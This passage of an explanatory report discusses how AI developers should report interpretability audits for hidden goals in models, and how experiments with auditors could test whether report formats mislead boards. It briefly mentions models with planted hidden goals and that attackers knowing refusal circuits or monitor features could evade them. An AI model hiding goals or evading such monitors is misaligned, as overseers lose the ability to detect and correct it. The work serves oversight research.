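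The full report names the doubts and shows how the estimate would change if they are justified. This is more useful than saying "some uncertainty remains", which is true of every test and so cannot help anyone decide about this one. The full report also lists events after which the finding no longer holds. This commits the company to changing its mind if one of them occurs, which a promise to monitor the model does not do.

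"Independent experts reviewed the work" could mean that two professors read the chapter describing it. A full report states which work the auditor repeated and which checks nobody outside has done. Judged by Grice's maxims, the misleading version is truthful, brief and mostly clear, but it gives a board less information than it needs. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not reveal the omission.

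### Length, cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Extra detail distracted people in the apartment experiments, which is a good reason to keep the board's version to one page. It is less of a reason to leave out error rates, since they take one line. If space is short, the company should cut the description of the tools before it cuts the number of hidden goals the tools missed.

The amount of work a report takes depends on its format. The invented company has already run its trial on test models, so reporting the results takes almost no extra work. Mahale's protocol needed thousands of analyses of a small model from 2019, and nobody has shown that the equivalent would be practical for a current one. A smaller version might vary only the choices that mattered most in earlier studies, though those may not be the ones that matter in a new model. Buhl and colleagues note that safety cases add the work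 of keeping records and writing out the argument, which templates can reduce. Safety cases also require good risk management, but that adds work only for developers that do not already have it.

The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. Barez and colleagues warn that someone who knows which circuit makes a model refuse dangerous requests could write requests that avoid triggering it. Attackers could also evade a monitor if they knew which features it uses. A developer therefore has good reason to withhold feature lists from the public, but much less reason to withhold how many features it searched or how often the method failed on test models. Details about the kinds of flaw the method misses could help an attacker, so the developer might give them only to the board, the regulator and an auditor bound by confidentiality. The public version should then state that something is missing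 and who has seen it, as METR did when Anthropic redacted its evidence.

Box-ticking may be the hardest problem to prevent. Kaas and Habli recount that safety cases spread partly because older rules had encouraged companies to tick boxes instead of understanding their risks. But people can also write a safety case as a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had treated the safety case largely as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. He concluded that a careful safety case could have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

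An AI developer that has released several models without disaster could easily make the same assumption. It could complete the one-page report by copying last year's and changing the numbers. One protection is to pay a reviewer to argue against release and print that reviewer's strongest remaining objection on the page. Boards can also compare successive reports. If the same doubt about natural flaws appears every year and nobody has tried to measure it, the company is recording its doubts without acting on them.

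## How can one test whether a report misleads its readers?

The one-page report for the invented company looks clearer than the misleading version, but nobody has shown that it leads to better decisions. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning readers to different report formats, all based on the same evidence, and comparing the decisions each group makes. The researchers must know which models are flawed to tell which decisions were mistakes.

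### Why ratings of trust and clarity are not enough

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the closest experiments with professionals. Its 235 participants included 65 compliance experts and 65 AI developers. Each participant read a short card about one supermarket system and a full impact assessment report about another, and after each wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. One system recognises faces at the checkout and the other reads number plates in the car park. Participants worked faster and wrote better emails with the card, and most preferred it to the report.

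Two raters scored the emails without knowing which format the writer had read. They gave full marks for a clear recommendation with varied arguments specific to the system. But they did not mark writers down for either supporting or opposing a system, so someone who recommended a dangerous system for several well-stated reasons could get full marks.

*RiskRAG* (2025) also had no right answer against which to check participants' decisions. Between 58% and 70% of participants, depending on their profession, preferred its new format for risk reports, and some groups became less confident in their decisions after reading. Lower confidence is an improvement if they had been too confident, but the study could not determine whether they were.

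### Mistakes, calibration and changes of mind

A wrongful approval is a decision to release a flawed model, and a wrongful refusal is a decision to hold a sound one. The two rates are

$$\text{wrongful approvals} = \frac{\text{flawed models released}}{\text{flawed models}}, \qquad \text{wrongful refusals} = \frac{\text{sound models held}}{\text{sound models}}.$$

An experiment needs to measure both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, because a format that frightens everyone into refusing would produce no wrongful approvals. For example, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) advises people who write for officials to say that a risk has a 10% chance of happening, not a 90% chance of not happening. This wording may make officials better at stopping dangerous systems, or it may just make them less likely to approve any system.

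The experimenter should also ask each reader how likely a hidden goal is. If a well-calibrated reader says 5% about each of 200 models, about ten of them will have one. But when one model in ten is flawed, a reader who says 10% every time is also well calibrated, without having opened a single report. The Brier score exposes this. It is the average of

$$(p - y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the reader's estimate and $y$ is 1 for a flawed model and 0 for a sound one. Lower is better. Saying 10% every time scores 0.090. With the invented company's method, a reader who says 2.4% after a clean search and 47% after a flag scores 0.062.

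Readers should also change their minds when the evidence changes. Suppose auditors read that the method caught 16 of 20 flawed test models, and are then told that it caught only 2, the same number it wrongly flagged among 20 sound ones. A clean search is then no evidence that a model is sound, so their estimate of the chance that the audited model is flawed should return from 2.4% to the 10% it was before the search. An auditor who moves from 2% to 3% has made about an eighth of the necessary change. This is a good way to catch a report that reassures people through its tone, because the correction changes the evidence but not the tone.

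When a report ends in a recommendation, the experimenter can measure how far people rely on it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, studied people who get advice from an AI, but their definition also suits a report. If $h$ is the reader's own first answer, $r$ the recommendation and $a$ the final decision, the reliance level is

$$\gamma = P(a = r \mid r \neq h),$$

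the share of disagreements in which the reader goes along with the recommendation. Over-reliance means a higher level than a perfect reasoner would choose with the same information.

Suppose auditors disagree with a report's recommendation 100 times, the recommendation is right in 60 of those cases, and the report contains enough detail to tell which. Ideally, auditors would accept the recommendation in those 60 cases and reject it in the other 40. An auditor who always accepts it is right 60 times. An auditor who accepts it 60 times at random accepts at the ideal rate but is right only 52 times on average, with 36 good acceptances and 16 good rejections. Guo and colleagues call the first auditor's shortfall reliance loss and the second's discrimination loss. Telling auditors how often the recommendation is wrong might fix reliance loss, but reducing discrimination loss requires details that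 help them judge each case.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) suggests studying reliance on an output separately from reliance on its explanation. An experimenter could do this by giving some readers the output without the explanation.

### How well could anyone have done?

Readers may wrongly approve many models because the evidence in a report is weak, even if the report doesn't mislead them. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) explains that researchers can attribute errors to the reader or the display only if the experiment has an uncertain state of the world (the model has a hidden goal or it doesn't), a set of actions (release or hold), a payoff for each combination of state and action, and a known relationship between the state and what readers see. A perfect reasoner could then work out the best decision.

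Auditors who take part in the test also need to be told how common hidden goals are and how serious a mistake would be. Otherwise, an auditor who approves a flawed model may have understood the report perfectly and assumed that flaws are rare. Hullman, Kale and Hartline examined 39 studies that reported faults in people's judgement when making AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 had given participants enough information to support that conclusion.

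Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, turn the idea into a measurement. Let $\theta$ be the state, $v$ the report and $S(a,\theta)$ the payoff for action $a$. A perfect reasoner who knows how common flaws are, but has no report, earns on average

$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[S(a,\theta)\big],$$

and with the report earns

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[S(a,\theta) \mid v\big]\Big].$$

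The difference, $\Delta = R_V - R_\varnothing$, is the value of the information in the report. Real readers earn some average payoff $B$. The last quantity, $R_B$, is what a perfect reasoner could earn by looking only at the readers' answers and never at the report. It measures how much information reached the readers, whether or not they acted on it sensibly. The shortfall then splits in two:

$$\text{not received} = \frac{R_V - R_B}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{not used} = \frac{R_B - B}{\Delta}.$$

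In the earlier count of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal, and the company's search leaves 20 of these flawed models and 810 sound ones unflagged. A board that accepts risks of up to 10% can score its decisions by giving 1 point for releasing a sound model, −9 for releasing a flawed one, and 0 for holding a model. Without the reports, releasing everything scores 900 − 900 = 0 points, the same as holding everything. With them, the board does best by releasing only the unflagged models, which scores 810 − 180 = 630 points.

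Now suppose auditors misread one report in ten, mistaking a flag for a clean result or the reverse. They rate 764 models as low risk, of which 26 are flawed, and 236 as high risk, of which 74 are flawed. A perfect reasoner who saw only these ratings would release only the low-risk group and score 738 − 234 = 504 points. The auditors release that group and half of the models they rated as high risk, perhaps because the report ended confidently. Releasing those additional 81 sound and 37 flawed models lowers their score by 252 points.

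| | Points | Share of the report's value |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner with the reports | 630 | 100% |
| Lost because information was not received | 126 | 20% |
| Lost because information was not used | 252 | 40% |
| Auditors' actual score | 252 | 40% |

Clearer wording might recover the 126 points, but recovering the 252 points requires something else, such as a line stating the highest risk at which the board would release a model.

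These auditors wrongly approve 63 of the 100 flawed models. Even a perfect reasoner would approve 20, because the search missed their flaws. No report format can lower that number without also making readers reject models they should release.

The split works only because the auditors gave risk ratings. If the experimenter had recorded just releases and refusals, a perfect reasoner given those decisions could do no better than copy them. $R_B$ would fall to 252, and the whole loss would appear to come from information the auditors had not received. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest asking for beliefs directly when the decision has only two options.

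### A trial of three formats

For the invented company, the experimenter would run the white-box search on models with and without planted hidden goals and write up each result in three formats. One group of auditors would get a "pass" or "fail" badge, another a two-page narrative of what the analysts did and found, and the third a layered report, with the one-page table first and the detailed results after it. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for website audits, between bare verdicts, explanations and reports linked to evidence, but does not carry it out.

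Each auditor judges ten models, one of which is flawed. Auditors know the payoffs and that a tenth of the models in the whole study are flawed, but not how many of their own ten are. They estimate each model's risk, then release or hold the model.

Suppose the experimenter expects 40% wrongful approvals with the narrative and hopes for 25% with the layered report. The usual aim is 80% power at the 5% level, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the formats are equally good. With one flawed model per auditor, each group needs

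$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.75)}{(0.40 - 0.25)^2} \approx 149,$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. That is about 150 auditors per group, or 450 in all. Comparing every pair of formats gives chance three opportunities to produce a difference, and a standard correction for this raises the number to about 200 per group. Smaller effects are much more expensive. Detecting a fall from 40% to 32% would take about 560 per group.

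The experimenter should also work out in advance how much more participants can earn by reading the report. In an example from Wu and colleagues, participants use a weather forecast to decide whether to salt a car park. A perfect reasoner earns 94.3 cents per decision with the forecast and 92 cents without it, and few people will study a chart to earn an extra 2.3 cents. In the trial of formats, a perfect reader earns 6.3 points on average over ten models, and someone who ignores the reports earns none, so the points have to be worth enough money to matter to a professional.

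Directors often gain from a release, so an experiment that pays participants only for good decisions could miss how that incentive affects what they read. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied people who used an AI's predictions of default to decide on loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. An experimenter could pay some auditors a bonus for every release and record whether they still open the lower layers of the report.

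### When there are too few auditors

Finding 450 people who audit advanced AI models may be impossible. A trial with 30 people per group would detect the fall from 40% to 25% only about one time in four. The observed gap would have to reach about 23 points to be statistically significant, so any significant fall would overstate the true fall of 15 points.

Having each auditor judge more flawed models helps, though less than it seems to, because one person's decisions resemble each other. If each auditor judges $m$ flawed models and the correlation between their decisions is $\rho$, the number needed per group is

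$$150 \times \frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}.$$

If each auditor judges four flawed models and the correlation is 0.3, this gives about 71 auditors. But if only one model in ten is flawed, each auditor has to judge 40 models to see four flawed ones.

Making half the models flawed would cut that to eight, but it would also change the decision. A clean search would then leave an 18% chance of a hidden goal, so a perfect reader facing a 9-point penalty would refuse every model, and the format could not affect the ideal score. The experimenter would have to lower the penalty below about 4.5 points to make approval worthwhile, and the trial would no longer represent a board that accepts risks of at most 10%.

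Other professionals are easier to find than AI auditors. Bogucka and colleagues recruited their compliance experts through an online platform, and Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments on how financial auditors use AI-supported advice. A sensible plan is to run the full trial with professionals like these and a smaller one with AI auditors, then check whether the results are similar. If the AI auditors do much better, the larger trial is a poor guide to how they read reports, but it may still be a fair guide to how directors do.

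### Has anyone done this with interpretability evidence?

A search of preprints and the web found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that gave interpretability evidence to human auditors, regulators or officials and measured their decisions. The two closest experiments used language models as readers.

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, asked a small language model to write reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies, identifying for instance who has to do what. Each passage came with a package of evidence. Some packages contained notes on the text, and others contained interpretability results showing how a second model, Gemma 2 2B, responded to the passage, including features with readable labels. In a control condition, the interpretability results came from a different passage, and the model writing the report was not told. Human reviewers scored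 the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

| Evidence supplied | Correct | Tied to the passage | Useful | Misuses evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Interpretability results | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Interpretability results from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

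With interpretability results, the auditing model cited about ten pieces of evidence per report, compared with about four when it had only notes. It cited almost as many in the 60 control reports, where the results came from the wrong passage. In 39 of these, reviewers rated both the correctness of the conclusions and the misuse of evidence at 4 or higher. Only 3 of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A supervisor who checked only whether the conclusions were plausible would have missed the misuse of evidence.

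The combined package produced the most useful reports, but it contained about 23 items on average, compared with about 3 in the notes, so the gain may not come from combining the two kinds of evidence. The task also differs from a model audit because the auditing model could still reach a correct conclusion by reading the passage, whereas someone looking for a hidden goal has no such text. Yoo did not test whether people would make the same mistakes.

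Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) applied the decision-theoretic approach to a small alignment audit in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They trained two models, one on data with toxic comments and one on data without them. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, simulated the reader and judged from sparse autoencoder features whether a model had been trained on the toxic comments. Giving it one or two features did not improve its accuracy, while three raised it by 2 percentage points and five by 4. They calculated that a perfect reasoner would get nearly all the useful information from the first three features, so the simulated reader left much of it unused.

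### Cheaper checks

A company that cannot run a trial can ask a few readers comprehension questions, such as how many of the 20 flawed test models the method missed. Wrong answers are more informative than right ones, because a reader who can't find that number can't use it, while a reader who knows it may still ignore it, like the auditors who released models they had rated as high risk. The question can also lead readers to a figure they might otherwise have skipped, so the company should ask it after they have decided. Even if all 20 readers in a small check answer correctly, as many as 14% of similar readers could still get it wrong.

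Another check is to give readers a sham report, for which analysts apply their usual tools to a network with random parameters and write up the output in the usual format. If readers find the sham as reassuring as the real report, their reassurance comes from the format. Guo, Ustun and Hullman found something similar when they reanalysed the experiment on fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

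A sham is a poor test if it is too easy to spot. Features from a random network may have labels so odd that any reader would be suspicious, so results borrowed from another trained model, like Yoo's control packages, make a harder test. A reader who rejects every sham may still misread a genuine finding about a thousand features as one about the whole model.

Language models are the cheapest substitute for human test readers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well they predict people's responses. In a comparison covering 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, a simulated improvement from a new report format would be almost no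 evidence of a real one, because the model would show an effect about as often when people showed none as when they showed one.

Researchers can correct for some of this by combining simulated readers with a smaller sample of real ones. Let $\bar{Y}$ be the real readers' average result, $\bar{f}_{\text{same}}$ the simulated average on the same cases and $\bar{f}_{\text{all}}$ the simulated average on a much larger set. The corrected estimate is

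$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} - \lambda\,\big(\bar{f}_{\text{same}} - \bar{f}_{\text{all}}\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the simulation gets. Suppose real auditors wrongly approve 40% of flawed models, and simulated auditors approve 30% of the same models but 34% of the larger set. The real auditors apparently got a slightly easy sample, and with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate rises to 44%. The gain in precision has been modest so far. In one study, 100,000 simulated decisions made a sample of 10,000 human ones about as informative as 11,275. A similar gain would reduce the 150 auditors per group to about 133.

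Language models used as stand-in readers may also lack the weaknesses the trial is meant to measure. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), the models did so well on one text task without AI advice that there was little room for explanations to help. A model that already knows what a sparse autoencoder is and how to apply Bayes' rule may cope easily with a report that would confuse a director.

Simulated readers are safer to use for finding faults in the study itself. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them this way to test draft questions. If some models interpret "Would you approve this model?" as asking about a public release and others as asking about an internal trial, the experimenter can fix the wording before putting the question to any of the few real auditors.
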